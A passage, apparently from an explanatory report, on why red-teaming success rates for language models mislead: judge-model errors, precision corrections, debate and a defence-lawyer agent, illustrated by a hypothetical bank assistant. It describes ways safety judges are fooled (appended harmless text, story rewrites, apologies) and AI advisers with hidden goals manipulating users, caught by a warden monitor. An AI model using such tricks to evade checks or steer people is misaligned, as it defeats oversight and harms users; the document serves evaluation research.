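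These factors are rough, since they rest on five targets and three kinds of harm. The measured properties of the instructions, together with the target, the original document and the kind of harm, explained only about 10% of the variation in attack success. The main patterns still held when the researchers repeated the work with a more advanced, unnamed model, first as the attacker and then as a target.

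Instructions that provoke more failures are better if the engineers want to find weaknesses to repair. But the manager is wrong to read the 8% success rate as a fact about the assistant alone, since another set of instructions might have given 5% or 11%. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions that produced it.

### Harmful requests that aren't harmful

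Even a red-team model that follows its instructions perfectly can produce meaningless successes if its goals are badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 "harmful" requests that another team had written to compare attack methods, each of which was supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, and with 80% or more in a few categories.

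Some of the requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps, or how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, so a high success rate may not mean the models were very unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly called for something OpenAI prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The team that wrote the requests had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy.

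The bank could easily do the same. Suppose one of its 100 goals is to get the assistant to explain how fraud checks work. The bank's website may explain this to customers, yet a helpful answer would still count as a failure. Even a perfectly accurate judge model would mark it as one, because the assistant did what the goal described.

### Do judge models do better than chance?

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that judge models do only slightly better on average than a coin flip when they assess replies to adversarial attacks.

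One study used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to test five attack methods on four open models. Human labellers rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. Four judge models, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, assessed the same replies. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy on a set of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy on all 100 requests was below 60%. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1's replies to requests made without an attack.

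Changing the score at which a judge calls a reply harmful did not solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues tested this with AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen harmful reply than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For replies from Llama 3.1, the AUROC of the judge JailJudge was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

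These results seem to contradict other tests of the same judges. In the sample that Wan and colleagues labelled, Llama Guard 3 made 23 errors in 1,040 replies and the HarmBench classifier made 27, so both were right at least 97% of the time. (That sample had few harmful replies, and a judge that passed everything would have been right 95% of the time.)

Much of the difference probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose their replies. They first screened every reply with another judge model, StrongREJECT, and sent only those it flagged to the human labellers. This saved a lot of work, because most attacks fail and most failures are obvious refusals. But it also removed the cases that are easy for judge models.

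The bank's judge model is right about 950 of the 1,000 replies (95%), but only 40 of the 80 that it flagged (50%). If the engineers tested a second, similar judge on those 80 replies alone, it would also score about 50%, even if it were right about nearly all of the other 920. "Near chance" therefore fairly describes how these judges do on replies that another judge has already misjudged or flagged, but not how they do on red-teaming replies in general.

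The finding still matters because a success rate counts only flagged replies. Of the 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT flagged, human labellers found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless, but the counts fit its statement that the labels became rarer as harmfulness increased. StrongREJECT's precision on this collection was therefore about 22%, although the figure depends on the mix of attacks and models that the researchers sent for labelling.

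Using more judges didn't help much either. When Schwinn and colleagues averaged several judges' scores, the average still didn't clearly track the human ratings. On some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. If the bank's judge model flags a polite refusal because it contains the word "password", a second judge with similar training may well do the same, and their agreement would give the manager false confidence.

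### Correcting for precision

Schwinn and colleagues propose a simple correction:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after this correction. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. With that many tries, it is likely to get a harmless reply that the judge wrongly flags as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 and its errors are independent, an attack with 10,000 tries would appear to succeed on 63% of goals against a model that never gave a harmful reply.

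The bank's test has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its judge wrongly flags about 4% of safe replies, and each goal gets ten attempts. If the false alarms occurred at random, a perfectly safe assistant would appear to fail on about 35% of the goals.

The bank can apply the correction directly to the share of attacks. The reported rate is 8% and precision is 50%, so the corrected rate is 4%, but the true rate is 5%. The correction removes the 40 false alarms but doesn't add back the 10 harmful replies that the judge missed, so the corrected rate is always too low when there are misses.

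Both kinds of error appear in the relation that Chouldechova and colleagues give between true and reported rates. Rearranged, it gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − share of safe replies wrongly flagged) ÷ (share of harmful replies caught − share of safe replies wrongly flagged)

For the bank, this is (0.08 − 0.042) ÷ (0.80 − 0.042), or 5%. The advantage is greater when the assistant changes, as the figures from before and after the engineers' repair show:

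| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 1% |
| Reported rate | 8% | 5% |
| Corrected with precision measured afresh | 4% | 0.8% |
| Corrected with precision from before the repair | 4% | 2.5% |
| Corrected for false alarms and misses | 5% | 1% |

The repair lowered the judge's precision from 50% to 16%, so the bank can't measure precision once and reuse the figure. The share of harmful replies the judge catches and the share of safe replies it wrongly flags may carry over better, provided that the repair hasn't changed the style of the assistant's replies. Both shares must be accurate, though, because if the judge really flagged 5% of safe replies after the repair and the bank still assumed 4.2%, most of the remaining "failures" in its estimate would be false alarms.

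The bank must also read some of the replies that the judge passed, or it won't know how many harmful ones the judge missed. Schwinn and colleagues left such replies out because labelling them would have used up their budget. At the bank, only 10 of the 920 passed replies are harmful. If reviewers read 100 of the 920 at random, they would expect to find about one harmful reply, and almost a third of the time they would find none, so they would need to read many more to estimate the misses precisely.

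The correction is less reliable for the share of goals. The bank's judge flagged replies under 30 of the 100 goals. Multiplying 30% by a precision of 50% gives 15%, but the 40 correctly flagged replies might fall under as few as four goals or as many as all 30.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. With a precision of 22%, each flagged reply has a 22% chance of being harmful. If the errors are independent, five flagged replies have a 71% chance of including at least one harmful reply, and ten have a 92% chance. But the judges were consistently wrong about some requests, so ten flagged replies to such a request could all be false alarms of the same kind. Having a person read a few of them is safer than relying on the calculation.

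They also offer a set of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable. Average accuracy on this balanced set was 70%, which is a clear improvement but still means three errors in ten. Using only these requests also changes what is tested. For instance, propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence, so a test limited to requests that its judge can score well might leave out the harms evaluators most need to know about.

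### Harm that judges miss

So far, most of the scoring errors have made systems look less safe than they are. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found large errors in the other direction. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful according to human labels, and had a language model rewrite them in different styles without changing what they said. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with them almost perfectly. The judge models were less consistent, particularly when the replies read like stories:

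| Judge model | Misses, original | Misses, as stories | False alarms, original | False alarms, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each percentage is out of only 50 replies, so the HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18. Rewriting the replies as bullet points, however, made all four judges slightly more accurate, and Llama Guard 3 became a little stricter with stories.

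The HarmBench classifier would have reported a success rate of 55% for the original replies and 39% for the stories, although the true rate was 50% for both. Correcting for precision, which was 80% for the originals and 82% for the stories, would hardly help. The corrected rates, 44% and 32%, are both too low and still differ by 12 points when they should be equal. The classifier's misses tripled from the originals to the stories, but an evaluator who looked only at precision would conclude that it had improved slightly.

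Adding harmless text had an even stronger effect. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original replies, missed every harmful reply when Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless answer to the end. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 94% as the added text grew longer. The researchers had in mind an adversary trying to evade a safety test. An honest assistant that follows each answer with several paragraphs of standard advice might cause similar errors by accident, though they didn't test that.

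Tone may also matter. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that irrelevant features of a reply could sway how judge models rate its safety. Schwinn and colleagues report that, in that study, an apology at the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If the bank's assistant apologises before reading out a stranger's balance, the judge may classify the leak as a refusal.

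Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judge models that agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to mislead, although developers usually defend a judge model by showing such agreement. Larger models were not necessarily harder to mislead either. Choosing a panel of judges with their known weaknesses in mind helped but did not solve the problem.

Whether false alarms or misses dominate depends partly on how safe the system is. Setting the reported rate equal to the true rate in Chouldechova and colleagues' relation gives the point at which they balance:

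balance point = false-alarm rate ÷ (false-alarm rate + miss rate)

The bank's judge wrongly flags 4.2% of safe replies and misses 20% of harmful ones, so its balance point, the true failure rate at which these errors cancel out, is about 17%. It will usually overstate the failure rate of systems that fail less often than that and understate the rate of those that fail more often, which makes safe and dangerous systems hard to tell apart. The HarmBench classifier's balance point was 65% with the original replies and 28% with the stories, so it overstated a true failure rate of 50% with the original replies and understated it with the stories.

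### How much harm counts as success

A rate can also change without any error by the judge, because people disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) scored the same replies by a lenient and a strict standard. A panel of judge models checked whether each reply was complete and structured, contained real values instead of placeholders, and gave specific details that someone could act on. The lenient standard required a reply to meet at least one of these three requirements, and the strict standard required all three.

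The test used seven harmful goals and six target models, for 42 attacks, and the researchers ran it three times:

| Run | Lenient successes | Strict successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 (100%) | 28 (66.7%) | 33.3 points |
| B | 41 (97.6%) | 29 (69.0%) | 28.6 points |
| C | 41 (97.6%) | 33 (78.6%) | 19.0 points |

An evaluator using the lenient standard would conclude that almost every attack works, but around three in ten fail to produce complete and usable instructions under the strict standard. The strict rate also varied by 12 points between runs with identical settings, so a manager who compared two systems on one run each could mistake chance for a difference in safety.

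The strict rate isn't necessarily the correct one. The same panel produced both rates, and in a small trial against human labels it had raised more false alarms than the researchers wanted. One of the models on the panel was also one of the targets. Strictness also suits some harms better than others. Half a weapon recipe may be useless, but leaking part of a customer's bank record is serious even without step-by-step instructions.

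Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 of them (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the share of cases that passed or failed. Only 36 had more than one level of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their severity levels.

Benchmarks also tend to treat every kind of request as equally common. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate, the share of harmful requests it doesn't refuse, by how often people make such requests. For Claude 3 Haiku, they give a failure rate of 19.4% for requests about violence and extremism and 15.2% for sexual content. But sexual requests were about seven times as common in their sample of real conversations. By their formula, failures involving violence would occur in about 0.15% of conversations and failures involving sexual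 content in about 0.9%, which reverses the order. (Their published table instead gives 1.15% for violence and 0.12% for sexual content, but these figures don't follow from its inputs.) Neither ranking accounts for severity, and a rare failure can still matter most.

### When two rates are comparable

Counting errors are most harmful when someone uses rates to claim that one system is safer than another, or that a repair has worked. Chouldechova and colleagues say that such a comparison is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and estimate them accurately (measurement validity).

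They explain the first condition with a medical example. If 65% of patients are alive two years after a new treatment and 40% are alive three years after the old one, the figures don't show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. No serious medical study would make that comparison, but they found a close equivalent in published red-teaming research.

A method called Generation Exploitation had a reported success rate of 89% against a version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for an older method called GCG, but it had 392 tries at each request while GCG had one. Generation Exploitation collected eight replies at each of 49 settings of the target model, and its success rate counts only the reply that another model picked as the most harmful-looking. GCG spent 500 steps improving its attack before receiving its single reply.

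Chouldechova and colleagues ran similar tests on two versions of Llama 2 to see how much the settings themselves mattered, with 49 replies to each request at every setting. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly all settings, and making the model's choice of words more random raised that rate only at the most extreme ones. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose considerably with randomness, because the replies to each request varied more.

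Repetition alone can rival a sophisticated attack. They sent each of the 160 requests described earlier to Llama 2 fifty times, unaltered, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original comparison had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judge models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Some of the 160 requests were also harmless. Still, a developer who claims a powerful new attack should first show that it beats sending the same request 50 times.

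Using the same judge throughout isn't enough to meet the second condition. In tests of one attack, judges often mistook a particular way that Claude 2.1 behaved safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request may also confuse the target into producing odd replies, which judges sometimes count as successes. Such an attack could look stronger than a plainly worded one only because the judge misreads more of the replies it produces.

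The bank's comparison of its assistant before and after the repair could meet the first condition if the engineers used the same goals, instructions, red-team model and number of attempts in both tests. To meet the second, they would need to check the judge's errors separately on each version. If the repaired assistant explained its refusals at length and mentioned passwords and account numbers each time, the judge might raise enough additional false alarms to hide the whole improvement. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that testers often cannot correct such problems afterwards unless they kept very detailed records, so the engineers would have to save every reply from both tests, including the ones the judge passed.

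## Whether hearing the other side corrects the evaluator

If the engineers save every reply, the bank can recount a wrong success rate, but it can't correct the manager's judgement in the same way once she has read that the assistant is "fundamentally unsafe". Courts deal with one-sided accusations by letting someone answer them. The bank could do this by giving a second model, a defender, the same transcripts and telling it to argue for the assistant.

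If critics add information, a defender should add more. If critics instead bias the manager, a defender might return her judgement to what the findings support, or might bias her in the opposite direction. An opposite bias would lead her to raise fewer false alarms but miss more real faults, without making her better at telling a safe assistant from a dangerous one.

Researchers have tested the effect of hearing the other side on how people handle reading comprehension, specialist questions, criminal cases and everyday decisions. None of the participants had to judge whether an AI system was safe.

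### One advocate or two

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that the proposal assumes it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

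In consultancy, a model argues for an answer without an opponent and responds to the judge's questions. Researchers usually assign it the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it will be right only half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced this format in 2023 as a comparison for debate. They found that people made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

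Giving the bank's manager the critic's report is close to the consultancy format, and adding a defender would make it a debate. The experiments by Elasky and colleagues match neither format, because their critic could agree with the answer it reviewed.

### Why hidden evidence matters

The first tests with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people read long passages and write convincing arguments for a correct answer and an incorrect one. These arguments didn't help other people, who had not read the whole passage, pick the correct answer. The team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

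Two years later, Khan and colleagues had more success with language models as the advocates. Their debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see, and debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) relates that judges agreed more often with a stronger consultant, which made their verdicts less accurate. In debate, however, more persuasive advocates improved the verdicts.

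Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak models to judge strong ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

When the judge can't see the passage, one advocate can supply a sentence that settles the question, and the other can supply a sentence that the first advocate left out. If the judge can see it, the advocates can only point to what is there or interpret it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks in this second case, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. Hidden evidence isn't enough to make debate work, though, since the judges in the 2022 experiments hadn't read the whole passage either.

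The bank's manager hasn't read the 1,000 transcripts, so a defender could show her something new, for instance that the assistant refused nine other attempts at the same trick. But if the dispute is over whether one reply she has already read counts as a leak, the defender has nothing new to show her.

A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time can leave a judge less accurate than one who gets no advice, so part of debate's lead over consultancy may come from the harm consultancy does.

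Much of the benefit seems to come from hearing a second side rather than from the exchange between the two sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a separate advocate for each answer. On easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one advocate, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. The bank might therefore get most of the benefit from two independent reports, without rebuttals.

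### When the first voice is usually right

In most of these experiments, the consultant was wrong half the time. Real advisers are often more accurate than that, and people know it. Recchia and colleagues therefore told participants that an AI model was right most of the time but not always, and tested in two studies whether simple forms of help could stop people from trusting it too much.

The first had 192 participants, who each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose them so that a language model had been wrong on exactly one of each person's four. Participants first guessed alone and were right 55% of the time. Half then read the model's arguments for both answers. Everyone questioned the model in a chat and gave a final answer.

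People who had read both arguments ended up right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The arguments made no significant difference to how much people improved, and people with the model's help did slightly worse overall than the model alone, which scored 75%. The arguments did make people more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so this gain had little effect on overall accuracy.

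It is less clear that the arguments helped people tell when the model was wrong. On average, the chat raised the odds that people gave the model's answer by a factor of about 2.9 if they had read both arguments and about 5 if they had not. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that the arguments would widen the gap between how far people moved towards the model's right answers and how far they moved towards its wrong ones, but they found no significant sign of this. Hearing both sides seems mainly to have made people trust the model less, whether it was right or wrong. It also made their stated probabilities less accurate overall, because the model deserved a fair amount of trust.

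In this study, people did not lose accuracy on the questions that the model got right. Kenton and colleagues found that weak judge models did. When an AI chose which answer to defend, adding an opponent made the judges more accurate if the AI had chosen a wrong answer and less accurate if it had chosen the right one.

Participants in the second study had much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list was a research plan rather than an opposing case, and it didn't help. People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Ten others, who researched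 the questions without seeing an AI answer, also scored 73%.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even in the group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers attribute it to confirmation bias, with people finding support for some claim in GPT-4's explanation and becoming more confident in its conclusion. Some of the added confidence may instead have come from misleading web pages, since a question that fooled GPT-4 may also be one that ordinary web pages get wrong. Whatever the cause, telling the manager to investigate the critic's claims herself may leave her more certain of them whether they are right or wrong.

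### Evaluators who start with the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues studied whether debate can correct people who already believe something false. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a true general belief about the topic, and the rest with a false one. Participants chose between two opposing statements about a detail of the topic, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, and then chose again.

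In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. The debate figures fit 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it. Random guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about one time in eleven. Debate moved people toward the right answer, but their accuracy was low to begin with and may not have ended up much better than guessing.

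Results for judge models were less consistent. Without any assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also wrote a true or false general belief into the judges' instructions. With a false belief, Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% accuracy before the debate to 8.1% after it. With a true belief, it rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. The debate seems to have reinforced whichever belief Sonnet 4 was given. By contrast, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under a false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%, which is still very low.

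A model told to hold a belief may partly be obeying its instructions, so these figures don't show how it would treat a belief it had reached on its own. But a bank that tells its judge model the assistant is probably faulty is giving it the same kind of instruction. Changing that instruction would be safer than relying on a defender to overcome it.

### A defence lawyer in the machine

The bank's problem is an accusation, and the closest experiment comes from criminal law. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) studied models that predict verdicts from a written account of the facts. These accounts largely follow the prosecution's version of events, and models that read them tend to convict.

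OBJECTION uses one language model as both judge and defence lawyer. The judge decides in three stages whether the conduct meets the definition of a crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant can be held responsible. At each stage the judge gives a first opinion, the lawyer looks for reasonable doubt, and the judge rules again. An acquittal at any stage ends the case.

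In one case, a man attacked the defendant with a knife after a quarrel over cards. The defendant pinned him down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, until the police came, and the man died. The judge model first ruled that the danger had passed once someone took the knife away. The lawyer pointed out that the man had kept struggling and threatening to kill, and that the defendant had called the police twice and begged them to hurry. These facts were already in the original account, but the judge accepted self-defence only after the lawyer raised them.

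Jeong and Lee tested the method on 3,412 South Korean judgments, of which 2,121 were acquittals. Their headline result is that wrongful guilty verdicts fell from 82.93% of innocent defendants to 16.69%. The first figure belongs to LJPIV, a separate system that they trained partly on invented cases of innocence. Other methods using the same underlying model, Qwen2.5-7B, make a fairer comparison:

| Method | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
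|---|---|---|
| Same three stages, no lawyer | 84.5% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary critic (Self-Refine) | 86.3% | 2.9% |
| Debate without fixed roles (Debate-Feedback) | 43.0% | 5.3% |
| OBJECTION | 16.7% | 31.3% |

The lawyer reduced the judge's wrongful convictions by 1,438, from 1,792 to 354, but it also reduced correct convictions by 275, from 1,162 of the 1,291 guilty defendants to 887. An ordinary critic did not greatly reduce wrongful convictions.

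We can check whether the lawyer made the judge more discerning or just more lenient by subtracting the percentage of innocent defendants the judge convicted from the percentage of guilty defendants it convicted. This gap is zero for a judge that convicts everyone or no one. It was 5.5 points without the lawyer and 52 with it, so the lawyer helped the judge tell guilty from innocent. The debate without fixed roles also had a gap of almost 52 points, so it distinguished the two groups about equally well, but it convicted more often.

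### Taking the lawyer out

For the ablation, in which researchers remove or replace parts of a system to find out what each part does, Jeong and Lee used other datasets, whose innocent cases were invented. These are the results on one of them, ELAM. The gap is again the share of guilty defendants convicted minus the share of innocent ones:

| Version | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted | Gap |
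|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 23.2% | 21.6% | 55 points |
| Lawyer removed | 38.8% | 2.0% | 59 points |
| Ordinary critic instead of lawyer | 56.4% | 2.0% | 42 points |
| Lawyer, but no structured summary of the facts | 8.0% | 62.4% | 30 points |
| Lawyer, but no separate stages | 34.8% | 68.0% | −3 points |

The judge convicted more innocent people when an ordinary critic checked whether its reasoning was sound than when it worked alone. Jeong and Lee think the critic went along with the prosecution's account because nobody had told it to doubt that account.

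The lawyer, however, did not improve the judge's discernment here. It prevented about 16 wrongful convictions per 100 innocent defendants but also freed about 20 more of every 100 guilty ones. Jeong and Lee describe it as a counterweight that moves the threshold for guilt rather than improving reasoning. On CAIL, the other dataset in the ablation, the lawyer both moved the threshold and improved reasoning, and the gap rose from 35 points to 55.

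Adding an opposing side does harm when the evaluator isn't leaning the other way. When Jeong and Lee added the lawyer to LJPIV, which had already learned to look for signs of innocence, the combination acquitted 99.6% of the guilty defendants in ELAM. With Llama 3.1, the judge had been fairly lenient on the Korean cases, and adding the lawyer raised the share of innocent people it convicted from 36.7% to 46.4%. With GPT-4.1 mini, that share hardly changed, going from 59.7% to 58.5%.

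The lawyer's instructions mattered as much as its presence. When Jeong and Lee tried milder instructions, wrongful convictions on the Korean cases rose from 16.7% to 58.8%. They present this as a useful way to tune the system, but it also means that whoever writes the lawyer's instructions can change many verdicts without changing the facts.

### From the courtroom to the release meeting

Suppose the bank's defender changed the judge model's verdicts in the same proportions as the lawyer did on the Korean cases. The judge would keep about 31 of its 40 correct flags and only 8 of its 40 false alarms. Total errors would fall from 50 to about 27, but misses would rise from 10 to about 19, and the reported success rate would fall to 3.9%, below the true rate of 5%. These proportions come from a small model judging criminal cases, so the example shows only the kind of trade-off the bank would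 face.

Criminal law accepts that trade because it treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than freeing a guilty one. Jeong and Lee defend the imbalance on the grounds that a wrongful conviction is irreversible and a wrongful acquittal can be corrected. For a release decision, wrongly approving the system may be the irreversible error. If the bank wrongly holds back an assistant on Monday, it can release it on Thursday, but it can't recover account numbers that a released assistant has already given to strangers. An AI system also has no right to a presumption of innocence, so the bank could reasonably ask its engineers to show that the assistant is safe.

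A court also rules on one past act, whereas the manager must predict how a system will behave with thousands of customers. Even if a defender explains away one transcript, one serious leak elsewhere may be enough to stop the release. And the law has a list of recognised defences that a lawyer model can work through, while safety evaluators often disagree on what counts as harm.

The original bias may also run in a different direction. The legal models leaned towards guilt because of the texts they had been given, whereas some judge models used in red-teaming raise many false alarms and others miss half the harm. The bank would therefore have to find out which way its own evaluator leans before adding arguments for the other side.

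### An adviser who watches the persuader

A second model doesn't have to argue for the opposite verdict. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), a "warden" model monitors a conversation between a person and an AI adviser, and privately warns the person when it detects signs of manipulation. The person can ignore these warnings. The warden cannot block or rewrite anything, and the adviser can't see what it writes.

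The researchers tested this with 120 people in four situations: hiring one of two candidates, choosing an investment, picking a business plan, and deciding which files a coding assistant could open. The AI adviser had a hidden goal in two of the situations, such as selling the fund with the highest fee, and gave honest help in the other two. Half the conditions included a warden, which ran on an older and weaker model than the adviser.

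People made the manipulative adviser's intended choice 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the situations and 19 points in hiring, where it could have been due to chance.

The warden also gave false alarms. With an honest adviser, people made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present. In the hiring task, it tended to mistake ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it treated the honest adviser's focus on the best expected return as possible manipulation. But in the business-plan task, it nudged people towards the better choice even when the adviser was honest.

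Half of the advisers in the experiment were manipulative, which favours the warden. If the bank counts both kinds of wrong decision equally, then by these averages a warden does more good than harm only when at least about one adviser in five is manipulative (8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 35.0) = 20%).

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the person. Full warnings with an explanation cut the manipulators' success by 23 percentage points more than a bare notice of risk did. Telling the model in advance to be sceptical worked fairly well, but several wardens worked better. The one-sentence warning to judge models in Brown and colleagues' experiments also worked fairly well. In one simulation, a lead researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model despite three unresolved red-team findings. But language models followed the warden's advice much more closely than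 people did, so the simulations are a poor guide to how a human reviewer would respond.

At the bank, a warden would read the critic's report and might tell the manager, for example, that all eight exchanges at the start of the report are already in the count. Unlike a defender, the warden doesn't have to claim that the assistant is safe. But the warden was built to catch advisers with hidden goals, and a critic model that exaggerates without a hidden goal may be harder to catch.

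### When a second voice adds information

A defender adds information when it points the manager to evidence she can check and hasn't seen or has overlooked. The nine refusals of the same trick would qualify, and so would the words in a flagged reply that show the customer was asking about his own account. If the defender can only call the assistant "robust" where the critic called it "fundamentally unsafe", her judgement may move back towards the middle, but the middle is right only if the critic and defender are equally biased.

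Whether the defender may concede also matters. If its instructions require it to defend every reply, the manager learns nothing from the fact that it objects, and she has to judge each argument on its merits. The lawyer in OBJECTION could answer "No Objection" when it found nothing to say for the defendant. If a defender with the same freedom were given the critic's eight worst exchanges, it might contest three and concede five, and the manager could then start with the five.

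## How far a red-team result should change a safety conclusion

Suppose the manager reads the five exchanges that the defender conceded and finds that all five are real leaks. She should then judge the assistant to be less safe. A critic distorts her judgement only if it shifts her further than the findings warrant, so we need to work out how large a shift they warrant before we can tell whether it has done so.

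### Odds before and after

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An evaluator's prior odds are her odds that the system is unsafe before she learns of a finding, and her posterior odds are her odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe.

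In this invented example, the manager gives the assistant a 20% chance of being unsafe, perhaps because one in five of the bank's earlier assistants were unsafe. Her prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The critic model then raises a serious alarm. The bank knows from past use that the critic does this for 90% of unsafe systems and 60% of safe ones, so the alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. Her posterior odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%.

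Counting assistants gives the same answer. Of 100 assistants like this one, 20 are unsafe and 80 are safe. The critic flags 18 of the unsafe ones and 48 of the safe ones, so 18 of the 66 flagged assistants, or 27%, are unsafe.

If the manager moves to 60% instead, she raises her odds from 0.25 to 1.5, as if the likelihood ratio were 6. That would be justified if the critic raised the alarm on only 15% of safe systems. Her mistake is the size of the change, not the 60% itself, since a colleague who started at 50% should end up at exactly 60% after the same alarm.

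The evaluator should change her estimate more when this critic raises no objection than when it objects. It raises none for 10% of unsafe systems and 40% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.25, so its silence should lower her estimate of the probability that the system is unsafe from 20% to about 6%. If a critic objects equally often to safe and unsafe systems, the ratio is 1 whether or not it objects, and an objection alone is no evidence about safety, however grave the wording. Its report may still contain evidence, such as five quoted leaks, which she can assess separately. But if she already has the reviewers' full count and it includes those leaks, the report's ratio is again 1.

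She could also go wrong by counting the same alarm several times. If the critic's report has eight alarming paragraphs and she applies a ratio of 1.5 for each, she gets a combined ratio of about 26 and a probability of 86%. Multiplying these ratios is valid only if the alarms are independent given whether the system is safe, and eight paragraphs by one critic about one assistant are not independent in this way.

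The same arithmetic works for single replies. The bank's judge model flags 80% of harmful replies and 4.2% of safe ones, a ratio of 19. Only 5 replies in 100 are harmful, so the prior odds are 5 to 95. A flag raises the odds to even, which matches the 50% precision from the first test. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that the simple pattern-matching scorers in most red-team software flag roughly 90% of harmful replies and 30% of safe ones, a ratio of only 3. With such a scorer, about 14% of the bank's flagged replies would be harmful.

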